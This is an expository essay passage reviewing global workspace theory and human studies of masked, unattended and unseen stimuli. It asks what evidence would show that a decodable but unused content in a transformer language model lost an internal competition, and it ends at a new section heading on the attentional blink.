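# Decodable but unused contents in transformers as evidence of a lost internal competition

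## What workspace theories say about contents that lose, and what a test must show

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models, which write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Researchers often find information inside these networks that seems to play no part in what they write. For instance, they might read from a network's internal activity which country a passage is about, then alter that information and find that the network still writes the same text. Networks carry unused information for many reasons, most of them mundane. One possible reason, drawn from a theory of the human mind, is that the information competed for a place in a small shared internal store and lost to something else.

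The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later developed a neuronal version. It is one of several theories of consciousness. Mudrik (2025) recalls a public debate in 2022 that included the neuronal version alongside integrated information theory, higher-order theories and recurrent processing theory. Much of global workspace theory concerns how a system with many parts handles information, and one can try to apply that part to an artificial network. A content here is whatever a state of the brain or the network carries information about, such as a word, a country or an object in an image.

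### A narrow stage and a large audience

People can keep about seven unrelated items in immediate memory, or about four if they cannot rehearse them, and if they hear a different story in each ear they follow only one. Yet direct observation shows that the brain is a huge collection of specialised networks that all work at once, mostly without consciousness. To reconcile these facts, Baars (1997), in *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, proposed that a store of limited capacity, the workspace, takes in a content and broadcasts it to all the specialised processors, each of which uses it in its own way. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, acknowledges a precedent in artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and co-workers had built programs in which separate knowledge sources shared a common "blackboard" and solved problems that none could solve alone.

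In Baars's metaphor, the workspace is a lit spot on a stage, the processors are the audience in the dark, and the contents are actors who compete for the light. Dehaene (2026) sets a strict limit, under which only one coalition of processors at a time can send its outputs to the workspace.

Baars uses the word "focus" to illustrate what happens to contents that stay unconscious. A reader takes the word in one sense and is unaware of its nine others, but on Baars's reading of the evidence, some of those stay active for a few tenths of a second before the brain settles on the right one. An unchosen meaning of this sort looks like a losing content, since the brain processed it, it was a candidate for the workspace, and it stayed out because the chosen meaning went in.

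### Ignition

The neuronal version gives the competition a mechanism. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, divided the brain into specialised processors with local or medium-range connections and a scattered population of workspace neurons whose long axons link distant areas. Several representations can coexist within the processors. In the workspace only one can be active at a time, and it inhibits the remaining workspace neurons. Workspace neurons also send signals back down, which decide how much each processor contributes. In the 1998 simulation, the activity of an excitatory unit follows the rule

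activity = sigmoid(A × F(D)),

where A is the weighted sum of the unit's ordinary inputs, D is the weighted sum of the signals descending from higher levels, and F rises from 0 when D is strongly negative, through 1 when D is zero, towards 2 when D is strongly positive. The workspace can therefore nearly double the effect of a processor's input, leave it alone, or all but cancel it. The input itself is still there in each case.

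On this account, contents enter the workspace abruptly. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated a hierarchy of four levels with two representations at each. A very short stimulus sent a pulse of activity up the hierarchy that then died away. If the stimulus lasted longer than a critical duration, the higher levels sent back enough activity to sustain the lower ones, and the whole chain reverberated for 200 to 300 milliseconds, regardless of how much longer the stimulus lasted. This sudden amplification is called ignition. Contents can lose because ignition is also exclusive: a state that had already ignited, even spontaneously, could block a new stimulus. In an earlier simulation by the same group, the first of two stimuli temporarily kept the second out of high-level processing.

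There is evidence of something similar in people. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) review recordings in which brain activity suddenly diverges between trials with and without conscious perception, about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. Researchers still disagree about which brain wave marks ignition. The usual marker is a late wave, but an earlier wave sometimes tracks reported awareness when the late one is absent.

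Philosophers distinguish access from experience. Access means that information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action, while experience means that there is something it is like to have that information. Whether a content lost a competition is a question about access, and answering it would not help settle whether the content is experienced.

### Too weak, or crowded out

A content can fail to reach the workspace without having lost to another content. In *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) sorted the cases by how strong the stimulus is and whether the person attends to it. The table gives their scheme, where "priming" means the influence of one stimulus on how a person responds to a later one.

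| State | Stimulus | Attention | Brain activity | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, unattended | Weak or interrupted | Absent | Very little | Little or no priming; no report |
| Subliminal, attended | Weak or interrupted | Present | Strong at first, weaker with depth; can reach the level of meaning | Short-lived priming; no report |
| Preconscious | Strong enough | Elsewhere | Intense, but confined to sensory and motor processors | Priming at multiple levels; no report while attention is elsewhere |
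| Conscious | Strong enough | Present | Amplified, lasting, spread to parietal and frontal areas | Report |

A subliminal stimulus is too weak to trigger ignition even when the person attends to it. Experimenters usually produce this state by masking, which means showing another image just before or after a brief one. Such a stimulus might have failed even if the workspace had been empty, so its failure is weak evidence that it lost to a competitor. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough to enter the workspace, but it stays in a sensory buffer for a few hundred milliseconds while the workspace is occupied. It may enter late if the workspace becomes free before something erases the buffer.

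Only the preconscious case, then, is plainly a lost competition, because the content would enter the workspace if whatever occupies it were removed. Dehaene and colleagues allow that the competitor may be either another stimulus or a task the person is busy with. This makes the competitor harder to find, since a task may not show up as the same kind of content as the one it kept out.

### What a transformer has in place of a stage

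A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position a layer reads the current vector and adds something to it:

x(next) = x + a + m.

Here a is the output of attention, which fetches information from earlier positions in the text, and m is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. The running vector x is the residual stream. After the last layer, an output head converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system converts these scores into probabilities, uses them to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

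Researchers often study transformers with linear probes and interventions. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a content from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. An intervention is a change an experimenter makes to those activations partway through the computation to see what it affects downstream.

Every later layer of a transformer can read the whole residual stream, so each content in it is physically available to many processes at once. Winners and losers, if a transformer has them, would be different directions in the same vector, so one could not tell them apart by location, as one might hope to with workspace neurons. Because layers only add to the stream, what an early layer writes persists unless a later layer happens to cancel it, so we should expect leftover contents.

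A single pass through the layers also lacks the kind of loops that sustain ignition in the brain models. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, discuss a study by the AI company Anthropic that reports a workspace-like set of representations in its model Claude. Dehaene and Naccache count the missing recurrence as a key difference from the brain, though they suggest that successive layers could play the role of successive moments. They also judge that ignition in Claude "remains to be fully demonstrated". By ignition they mean competitive, all-or-none entry, which the idea of a losing content depends on.

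### Three claims, and the gap between them

To say that a transformer holds a losing content is to make three claims:

1. The content is present. A probe recovers it from the activations at some layer and position, which makes it decodable.
2. Stated outputs do not depend on it. When an experimenter removes the content's encoding or replaces it with another, those outputs stay the same. The content is then inert, relative to those outputs and those interventions.
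3. A rival's entry is the reason. The content was a candidate for a store of limited capacity, a rival entered, and without the rival the content would have entered and the outputs would have come to depend on it.

Suppose a model is given a sentence about someone mooring a boat at the bank and then answers a question about the place. A probe finds the financial sense of "bank" in an early layer, but erasing that sense does not change the answer. This resembles Baars's unchosen meanings of "focus", and the financial sense may have lost a competition with the riverside sense. But the network may also attach both senses to the word in every sentence, before it has used any of the context, and answering the question may not have required any later layer to use the financial one. Probing and erasure would give the same results in both cases.

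The trace of the financial sense might also go unused because it is too weak to affect the network's processing, even if a probe trained specifically to find it can detect it. That would be closer to the subliminal case than to the preconscious one.

In brains, information can also go unreported without having lost a competition. The 2006 paper lists three kinds of knowledge that remain permanently inaccessible. The first is stored in connection strengths and never appears in neural firing, so a probe on activity would miss it too. The second is present in the firing, but not explicitly. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex jointly encode everything in a scene, including faces, but a person would not see the faces without the later areas that extract them. The third is explicit but lies in circuits with no suitable connection to the workspace, such as those that regulate breathing.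 The visual cortex example should concern anyone who relies on decoding, because a sufficiently powerful classifier could find faces in that activity even though no face content had ever been a candidate for entry to the workspace.

A content may lose a real competition without having competed for the workspace. The 1998 paper by Dehaene and colleagues simulated the Stroop task, in which a person sees the name of one colour in ink of another. When the network had to read the word, the word's pathway drove its response faster and more strongly than the ink's pathway did, and inhibition between neighbouring units quickly extinguished the response to the ink. The network needed the workspace only when it had to name the ink against the pull of the word; the workspace then amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units. So in the reading task, the ink colour was present in the input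 and lost to a competitor without changing the answer, but the two did not compete for the workspace. Baars's example does not rule out that the meanings of "focus" could also lose in this local way. If removing the riverside sense of "bank" restored the financial one, that would be evidence that the two had competed, but not enough to show that they had competed for a store that serves many processes.

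### Inert, or only cut off from report

The second claim refers to "stated outputs", and it is not obvious which outputs to state. The human theory allows a losing content to have some effects. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, write that a process without workspace amplification "may still contribute to cognitive performance, but only unconsciously". It loses its place in the kinds of processing that they tentatively list as needing consciousness: holding information for long after the stimulus has gone, combining operations in new ways, and starting an action on purpose, which includes reporting. In one experiment they describe, people could learn to exploit a colour word that usually predicted a different ink colour, but only if they saw the word consciously. When they did not, the word still affected their responses in the ordinary automatic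 way.

On that model, a losing content in a transformer should be missing from report and flexible use, but might well affect other behaviour. These effects are hard to separate because a transformer produces both automatic and flexible behaviour through the same output head, as probabilities over the same tokens. The experimenter has to draw the line between tasks, or between small shifts in probability and changes of answer, and a critic can always ask why the line falls there. Requiring that the content have no effect on output at all is a cleaner standard and easier to check, but it would exclude a content that nudged the model towards related words while the model could neither name it nor reason with it. That case is the most like a preconscious stimulus in a person.

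## Masked stimuli: processing without report

Much of the evidence that people can process a content they can't report comes from backward masking, in which a second image (the mask) follows a brief first image (the target) by a few hundredths of a second. If the gap is short enough, people say they saw only the mask, but the target can still affect what they do next.

### One trial in milliseconds

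In one kind of trial in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007), a digit appears for 16 milliseconds, slightly away from where the participant is looking. Letters appear around the digit's location 50 milliseconds after its onset and stay for 250 milliseconds. The participant must then say whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, guessing if necessary, and move a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility".

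The letters appeared at one of six intervals after the onset of the digit, from 16 to 100 milliseconds. People mostly reported seeing no digit at 33 milliseconds and mostly reported seeing one at 66, with an average threshold of 44 milliseconds. On trials they rated as unseen, their judgements of whether the digit was larger than 5 were not reliably better than chance at the two shortest intervals, but were better than chance at 50 and 66 milliseconds.

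### Unseen numbers and the responses they favour

In masked priming, the experimenter flashes a word or number (the prime), masks it, and then shows a clearly visible target to which the participant has to respond quickly. The experimenter measures whether the prime speeds up or slows down this response, so the participant need not say anything about the prime. In the simplest version, which Dehaene (2002) describes, the prime is sometimes the same word as the target, and people respond faster when it is. Experimenters can work out how far the brain processed the prime by varying how closely it resembles the target in appearance, sound or meaning.

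Dehaene and colleagues published the best-known experiment with numbers in 1998. As *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* recounts, participants judged whether a visible number between 1 and 9 was larger or smaller than 5, and a heavily masked number came just before it. If the visible number was 9, for example, a masked 6 called for the same answer and a masked 4 for the opposite one. People were faster and more accurate when the two numbers called for the same answer, although they could not detect the masked ones. Many laboratories have since found this effect with many kinds of stimulus.

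Brain recordings from the 1998 experiment also showed that the brain covertly began to prepare the response the unseen number called for, even when that meant preparing the wrong hand. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) take this and related results to show that masked numbers reach the stages at which the brain codes quantity and prepares a movement. Dehaene's interpretation is that people consciously set up a chain of processes when they hear the instructions, and the unseen number then runs through it.

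A less impressive explanation is that someone who repeatedly classifies visible digits may come to associate each digit with a key, so that an unseen 6 would trigger the "larger" key without the brain working out that 6 is more than 5. According to Sackur, the controversy over masked priming moved to this possibility after 1998. Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues tested it in *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing* by asking people to compare visible two-digit numbers with 55. Masked numbers affected the responses even if they had never appeared among the visible ones, and so could not have become associated with a key. This is good evidence that the effect can draw on what the numbers mean. The experiments also found paradoxical priming effects that came from the task's context, so long-term knowledge of numbers is probably not the only source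 of the priming.

Masked priming tends to be brief. *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* reports that a masked word influenced how people judged the meaning of a visible word only if the visible word followed within about 100 milliseconds. Pairs with a masked first word also had no measurable effect on the next pair, whereas fully visible pairs did.

A transformer has no reaction time in this sense, because it runs every token through the same number of layers. The nearest equivalent to priming would be a shift in the probabilities of the possible answers, often too small to change the answer the model gives.

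### What grows gradually and what jumps

Del Cul and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people did the digit task. They subtracted the activity recorded when the mask appeared alone, which left five waves evoked by the digit. In the waves' names, P and N stand for positive and negative voltage.

| Wave | Approximate start after the digit | As the interval before the mask grows | Seen and unseen trials at 50 ms |
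|---|---|---|---|
| P1a | 85 ms | No reliable change | No reliable difference |
| P1b | 115 ms | Grows, without a jump at the threshold | No reliable difference |
| N1 | 150 ms | No reliable change | No reliable difference |
| N2 | 180 ms | Grows, without a jump at the threshold | No reliable difference |
| P3 | 270–300 ms | Jumps between 33 and 66 ms | Larger when seen |

To decide whether a wave jumped, the researchers compared its growth around the threshold with its growth on either side. If A(t) is the size of the wave at an interval of t milliseconds, a jump requires that

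A(66) − A(33) > [A(33) − A(16)] + [A(83) − A(66)].

Each side of the inequality covers about 33 milliseconds, so a wave that grew linearly would give roughly equal values on both sides. Only the P3 satisfied the inequality, and only the P3 matched the shape of people's visibility ratings.

The last column of the table comes from a second check, which held the interval at 50 milliseconds and sorted the trials by what people reported. Seen and unseen digits evoked the same activity until about 270 milliseconds and then diverged. Unseen digits still evoked more activity than the mask alone in every wave except the N2, and that includes a small P3. Some activity from an unseen digit therefore reaches the late stage, but it is weak and soon dies away. When people see the digit, the brain amplifies this activity, as the ignition account predicts.

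The larger P3 might reflect a general increase in alertness rather than more information about the digit. It might also reflect preparation to report, since participants had to rate visibility on every trial.

### Decoding a location that nobody saw

In *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, Salti, Monto and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by decoding the content itself. They flashed a short tilted line at one of eight positions on a circle and then masked it, adjusting the mask's contrast for each person so that about half of the lines would go unseen. Participants indicated where the line had been, guessing if they had to, then said whether they thought they were right and whether they had seen it. They were told to answer "unseen" only if they had no perception at all of its location. The twelve people included in the analysis chose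 the right position on 50.7% of unseen trials and 86.6% of seen trials, where chance was 12.5%.

For each moment after the flash, the researchers trained a classifier on the electrical and magnetic recordings to assign a probability to each of the eight positions. Chance was 0.125. Between about 270 and 800 milliseconds, the average probability given to the true position was 0.162 when people saw the line and located it correctly, 0.155 when they located it correctly without seeing it, and 0.143 when they neither saw it nor guessed right. Before about 270 milliseconds, the three kinds of trial did not differ. The brain thus kept the location of an unseen line for up to 800 milliseconds, even when the guess was wrong, and amplified the location when the person saw the line.

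All these probabilities are low because single-trial recordings are noisy, and the amplification is small. The gap between right and wrong guesses on unseen trials (0.012) is wider than the gap between seen and unseen trials with right answers (0.007). On their own, these averages fit two interpretations equally well: the late signal could track whether people guess correctly or whether they see the stimulus.

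Two further comparisons are better evidence that seeing involves something extra. The researchers trained a simpler classifier to tell left from right. Trained on unseen trials, it worked just as well on seen ones, but trained on seen trials, it did worse on unseen ones. Seen locations therefore seem to have the same code as unseen locations, plus something more, which the researchers traced to superior parietal and superior frontal cortex. They also tested whether a classifier trained at one moment still worked at later moments. For seen lines it stopped working after about 160 milliseconds, as though the brain were passing the location through a series of stages and encoding it differently at each. For unseen lines it worked for longer. Salti and colleagues think an unseen location stays in a single state and slowly decays because the brain never passes it on.

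This last sign would be of little use in a transformer, because contents stay in the residual stream by default, whether or not they have lost a competition.

Location steered the guesses on unseen trials as a whole. On the unseen trials with wrong guesses, it may still have had an effect that other influences outweighed. The researchers selected these trials by their result, so they are not clear human examples of content that is decodable but unused. An experimenter who finds the right answer encoded in a language model on questions it gets wrong faces the same difficulty, and would have to change the encoding to find out whether it had any effect.

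### Guessing right after four seconds

Unseen stimuli sometimes have effects long after priming stops working. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) flashed a square at one of 20 positions, masked it, and had people indicate its position after a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds. On trials that people rated "not seen", the lowest visibility rating, they still chose the exact position 22.4% of the time, and 21.1% after the longest delay, where chance was 5%. A visible distractor during the delay made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, people also had to remember one or five digits. On unseen trials, their answers were less precise with five digits than with one, but correct as often. Precision on seen trials did not change.

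Magnetic recordings of the brain carried information about an unseen location until roughly 500 milliseconds after the flash, but the researchers could not track it during the rest of the delay. They propose that the brain stored the location in temporary changes to the connections between neurons. In their simulation, the strength of a connection is proportional to u × x, where u is the probability that a neuron releases its transmitter and x is the fraction of transmitter still available. Firing raises u and lowers x, and these changes outlast the firing by several seconds. With a weak mask in the simulation, the neurons that coded the location kept reactivating during the delay. With a mask above a critical strength, they stopped firing, but a nonspecific signal to all the neurons at the end of the delay could reactivate the right group more often than chance.

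Content can disappear from brain activity and still affect a later response. Transformers do not change their connections as they process text, but they store results from earlier tokens, which attention can retrieve at later ones. So even if a probe does not detect the content at the current token, attention may later retrieve it from an earlier one.

Researchers dispute whether people hold unseen locations in working memory proper. Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, reviewed experiments said to show an unconscious working memory store and concluded that the evidence did not support one. One difficulty they raise is telling which store an experiment taps, because there may be other short-term visual stores, including a contested one that would last several seconds.

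It is also unclear whether people can do anything with an unseen location besides recall it. In a 2019 experiment by Trübutschek and others, participants sometimes had to mentally rotate the remembered position before answering, and they beat chance even for squares they had not seen. The researchers suggested that the location became conscious before people rotated it. Eriksson, Fontan and Pedale (2020), in *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness*, call this speculative. Brain recordings during the rotation period did not distinguish trials with a seen square from trials with no square, so there was no marker of conscious rotation to look for on the unseen trials. If people can rotate a location that stays out of the workspace, then flexible use is not a reliable sign of entry, which is a problem for any attempt to define losing contents by what they cannot do.

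### Unseen images in frontal cortex, and in a network

In the experiments so far, people who reported seeing nothing could usually still guess better than chance. Mei, Santana and Soto (2022), in *Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains*, looked for contents in the brains of people who could not. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Mei and Soto (2025), in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, describe the design and reanalyse the data. Seven participants each completed 1,728 trials over six days. On each trial they saw about 200 milliseconds of visual noise, a very brief picture, and another 200 milliseconds of noise. They then said whether the picture showed something animate or inanimate, and rated their experience of it as none, a brief glimpse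 or clear. On the trials rated as no experience, four of the seven told animate from inanimate no better than chance, while the other three did better.

The 2022 study nevertheless decoded unseen contents, even those people could not discriminate, from activity patterns along the visual pathway and in parietal and frontal areas. Classifiers trained on seen pictures also worked on unseen ones, so the two kinds of representation overlap.

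In the 2025 analysis, Mei and Soto predicted the brain's response to each picture from its features in ResNet50, an image-recognition network. They fitted the predictions to one participant and tested them on another, checking whether pictures that should evoke similar patterns of activity did so. The predictions succeeded in both visual and fronto-parietal areas, for seen and unseen pictures, even when the analysis included only participants performing at chance. One weakness is that the analysis treats the 42 ordered pairings of its seven participants as independent, although each person appears in twelve of them.

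Mei and Soto conclude that the fronto-parietal cortex is unlikely to serve conscious perception by broadcasting information, because unseen contents are there too. They suggest that it may instead represent the brain's own perceptual states, as in higher-order theories. This conclusion seems premature. Del Cul and colleagues had already found that unseen digits evoke a small, brief version of the late wave, and Salti and colleagues had decoded unseen locations from superior frontal cortex. The workspace account is compatible with weak activity in these areas as long as it does not ignite, and fMRI is too slow to distinguish transient activity from activity that sustains itself for a few hundred milliseconds. The result does rule out using a content's location to test whether it has entered the workspace. Similarly, if someone identified a workspace in a transformer, finding a content inside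 it would not by itself show that the content had been broadcast.

The 2022 study also includes a simulation with artificial networks, which is the closest thing in this literature to the transformer case. *Assessing the representation of seen and unseen contents in human brains*, a thesis on the same project, summarises the result. The researchers trained several image-recognition networks on the same task as the human participants and gave them noisy pictures. Even when a network failed to classify the pictures, a decoder could recover the category from the network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output.

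These were feedforward networks, in which activity passes once from input to output, and the task did not make the pictures compete. The experimenter could decode more than the networks reported, probably because a network's output layer applies one fixed rule to the hidden activity, while the experimenter can fit a new rule to whatever signal survives the noise. In the simulation, then, content was present in a network but missing from its answers without having lost a competition.

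### Unseen, or weakly seen?

Nearly all of the human results depend on people reporting that they saw nothing, and people differ in how much they need to see before they say they saw something. If each flash leaves some evidence in the brain and a person answers "seen" only when that evidence exceeds a criterion, trials that fall just short will count as unseen even though the person had a faint impression. That impression could explain the good guesses. Mei and Soto acknowledge that critics have attacked research on unconscious processing for this reason and for using too few trials to establish that people are at chance.

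In its simplest form the objection is that some clearly seen trials received the wrong label. One can work out how many there would have to be. If mislabelled trials were as accurate as other seen trials and all the rest were pure guesses, the fraction of "unseen" trials that people had in fact seen would be

(accuracy when unseen − chance) / (accuracy when seen − chance).

For Trübutschek and colleagues this is (22.4 − 5) / (69.1 − 5), or about 27%, and for Salti and colleagues it is about 52%. Occasional slips could not explain percentages this high. But the calculation does not rule out the more serious form of the objection, that participants made no slips and saw the stimulus slightly on many of the "unseen" trials.

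But Del Cul and colleagues can point to the visibility ratings, which clustered at the two ends of the scale at intermediate intervals. If seeing came in degrees, we would expect many ratings in between. However, their cut-off for "not seen" was generous, since it included any rating in the lowest quarter of the scale.

Trübutschek and colleagues looked instead for signs of seeing in brain activity. When people had seen the square, brain rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second weakened over frontal and central sensors throughout the delay. On unseen trials they did not, even when the answer was right. The researchers also found no sign of the chosen position before it was time to respond, which should have been there if people had made an early guess and consciously remembered it. In another check, they trained a classifier to tell seen from unseen trials, then tested it on unseen trials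 with right and wrong answers. If the right answers came from trials that people had in fact seen, the classifier should have separated the two. It failed to do so using the rhythms, but using the evoked responses it performed above chance for a time between about 370 and 720 milliseconds, which overlaps the period when seen trials usually diverge from unseen ones. The researchers judged these data too noisy to settle the matter.

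The best reply is to use stimuli that people cannot discriminate or detect even when forced to choose, because a person's criterion affects what they say they saw much more than it affects their choice between two options. Masked number primes meet this standard for detection and still affect behaviour. The four participants in Mei and colleagues' study who performed at chance also meet it, but the evidence that they processed the stimuli comes from brain activity, not behaviour. *Electrophysiological activation by masked primes* describes a consensus, with some remaining doubts, that priming without awareness exists, but leaves open whether such priming can depend on the meaning of the stimulus.

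The objection matters for tests of transformers whether or not they experience anything. A model, too, may hold a content strongly enough to pick it from a list but not to mention it unprompted. An experimenter who asks only open questions could then conclude that the model lacks access to the content, when it only has a high threshold for mentioning it. Experimenters should therefore use forced-choice questions as well.

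### Unreportable, but not inert

Masked stimuli speed up responses, prepare a hand to move and steer guesses. This is a reason not to require that a losing content in a transformer have no effect on output. For the participants in the fMRI experiments who performed at chance, the pictures came closer to having no effect, but the researchers tested only one use of them, judging whether they showed something animate or inanimate. A priming test might have found an effect.

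However, masking is a poor model of losing a competition, because it weakens the signal. Eriksson and colleagues warn that a masked stimulus may be too weak for the brain to process at all, and that different ways of hiding a stimulus allow different depths of processing. In one experiment they cite, people's brains joined separate shapes into one illusory figure when the attentional blink (a brief lapse of attention after an earlier stimulus) kept the shapes from awareness, but not when a mask did.

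The target and mask compete in a sense. In Del Cul and colleagues' recordings, the early waves evoked by the mask shrank as the interval between digit and mask grew, while the N2 evoked by the digit became larger. The N2 began at a fixed time after the digit and stopped at a fixed time after the mask, as if the mask had cut it off. But this competition takes place in visual and parietal areas before the P3 begins, so the digit's signal may be too weak to trigger ignition when it reaches the later stage, regardless of what else is active there.

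People would see the digit if the experimenter left out the mask, but this doesn't show that the mask is the digit's rival, because leaving it out also lets the signal from the digit build up for longer. Deleting a supposed rival from a transformer's prompt could mislead in the same way, since it might strengthen the encoding of the other content in the early layers. It would be more informative to leave the prompt unchanged and erase the rival only after the network has encoded both contents.

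## Inattentional blindness and the attentional blink: visible stimuli that lose to a rival

Psychologists can make people miss an easily visible stimulus by occupying their attention, without weakening the signal as a mask does. In inattentional blindness, people busy with a demanding task fail to notice something unexpected in plain view. In the attentional blink, people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of images often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. Dehaene and colleagues (2006) class the missed stimuli in both cases as preconscious.

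### Missing what is in plain view

*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an early demonstration in which Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen superimposed three films, two of people passing basketballs and one of a woman walking across the screen with an umbrella. Seventy-nine percent of participants counting one team's passes missed the woman. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris made the effect famous in 1999 by sending either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit through a basketball game. Participants counting passes missed these events 46% of the time.

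Arien Mack and Irvin Rock used a simpler task. A cross appeared briefly on a screen, and participants judged which of its arms was longer. On one trial a small black square appeared near the cross, and on average 25% of participants failed to notice it. The rate varies greatly with the design. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* that it exceeded 80% in some of Mack and Rock's studies.

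People's task strongly affects what they miss. In one experiment by Nartker and colleagues, participants watched moving black and white squares and counted how often those of one colour bounced off the display's walls. An extra black or white shape crossed the display for five seconds. When the shape had the colour they were ignoring, 87% said they had noticed nothing, compared with 29% when it had the colour they were following.

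The brain also seems to process an unattended stimulus further than a masked one. *Latent Memory of Unattended Stimuli Reactivated by Practice* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which one group did not attend to a figure made of texture and another group could not see it because of a mask. The relevant part of the visual cortex responded more to the figure in the inattentive group than in the masked group. But even in the inattentive group, the difference in response between displays with and without the figure was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so this is weak evidence.

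### What the brain registers of an unnoticed pattern

In 1999 Geraint Rees and three co-workers tested whether the brain reads a word that a person is looking at but ignoring. Participants saw a rapid series of drawings overlapped with letters, which sometimes formed words, and attended to either the drawings or the letters. When they attended to the drawings, fMRI showed no difference between the brain's responses to words and to meaningless strings. Rees and co-workers concluded that people are blind to a word they ignore, rather than seeing it and then forgetting it. *Inattentional Amnesia to Words in a High Attentional Load Task* used the same design with electrical recordings and came to the opposite conclusion, because ignored words and meaningless strings did evoke different activity. fMRI is slow and can easily miss a brief response, so the earlier null result does not show that the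 words went unprocessed.

Electrical recordings need a hundred or more trials, but people stop being blind to an object as soon as someone asks them about it. Pitts, Martínez and Hillyard (2012), in *Visual Processing of Contour Patterns under Conditions of Inattentional Blindness*, solved this problem with an object that people can overlook hundreds of times. Their 38 participants viewed a grid of short tilted lines inside a ring of red discs and pressed a key whenever a disc dimmed. During the first phase, some of the lines aligned to form a square 240 times, for 300 milliseconds each time. When the researchers then asked about patterns in the grid, 20 of the 38 had not noticed the square. In the second phase, participants repeated the disc task with the same kinds of display, and everyone saw the squares. One participant remarked, "now I can't stop seeing the square!" In the third phase,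 they ignored the discs and looked for diamond shapes among the lines.

The researchers compared the activity evoked by squares with that evoked by random lines. The table shows which differences appeared in participants who had missed the squares at first.

| Difference between squares and random lines | Watching discs, squares unnoticed | Watching discs, squares noticed | Looking for shapes in the lines |
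|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the head, 220–260 ms | Present | Present | Present, about 40 ms earlier |
| Both sides of the back of the head, 300–340 ms | Absent | Present | Present, about 80 ms earlier |
| Several later waves | Absent | Absent | Present |

Pitts and colleagues attribute the first difference to the brain automatically joining lines into contours, and the second to awareness. On this interpretation, the brains of people who did not notice the square had still detected it.

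Shafto and Pitts (2015), in *Neural Signatures of Conscious Face Perception in an Inattentional Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the three phases with line drawings of faces, which appeared 360 times behind moving green dots. Fifteen of the 30 participants they analysed did not notice the faces. When people missed the faces, the N170, an early wave that faces reliably evoke, was absent, though Shafto and Pitts had expected it to be present. The later wave associated with awareness was also absent. Both waves were present once people had noticed the faces.

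This result makes it harder to treat every unnoticed stimulus as a content that lost a competition. The brain had joined the lines of the unnoticed squares, but there is no sign that it had put together the unnoticed faces. If it had not, "face" was never a candidate for the workspace, even though the drawing was in full view. Hutchinson reviewed the neural research on inattentional blindness and found clear evidence of processing only up to intermediate levels. A strong stimulus does not guarantee that a particular content has formed, so researchers have to check for the content itself.

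### Seeing something that does not matter

In the second phase, participants could see the squares or faces but did not need them for their task. As *The No-Report Paradigm* describes, comparing this phase with the first shows what changes with awareness, and comparing it with the third shows what changes when people have to act on what they see. Many earlier experiments had not separated these two effects.

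Workspace theorists have often linked ignition with the P3b, a part of the late P3 wave. In the face experiment, the P3b appeared only in the third phase, and people who saw the faces but did not need them showed none. Cohen (2024) notes that in many experiments the P3b or activity in frontal and parietal areas disappears when people do not have to report what they see.

In *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*, Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026) tested this with a larger sample and three degrees of awareness. Participants counted rectangles that crossed the middle of a display while an ambiguous face made of lines appeared behind them. The researchers told one group nothing about the face, another to expect lines, and a third to expect a face. After exclusions, 32 people had noticed nothing, 23 had seen lines and 30 had seen a face. Seeing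 lines was associated with extra activity at the back of the head from about 190 milliseconds, and seeing a face was associated with further activity on the right side from about 233 milliseconds. The groups did not differ reliably at the P3b's usual site, although people who saw the face showed weaker positive activity elsewhere from about 350 milliseconds.

The P3b could still mark awareness if people noticed the irrelevant face on only some trials, because this would dilute any wave that marks awareness. Hense and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, which arises because they asked about awareness only afterwards. However, dilution would also have affected the earlier waves, which were still detectable.

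The irrelevant but visible face had little or no role in the task, yet people could report it when asked. This matters for identifying losing contents, because an experimenter who measured only the task would have had trouble telling this face from one that people had failed to notice.

The experiments are less clear about whether the distracting task and the unnoticed stimulus compete. In the experiment with squares, people who missed them detected 67% of the dimmed discs and people who noticed them detected 70%, which is not a reliable difference. Noticing the squares in the second phase did not reliably reduce disc detection either. If the disc task had kept people from noticing the squares by filling a store that holds one thing at a time, we might expect them to detect fewer discs when they did notice the squares. They may not have done so because discs dimmed on only a tenth of trials,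 so briefly switching attention to the lines would usually have done no harm. In the counting task of Hense and colleagues, people who saw the face did count less accurately, with an average error of 13%, against 9% for people who noticed nothing. But the researchers had told the first group about the face, and some of them may have been looking for it.

### The attentional blink: a rival with a name

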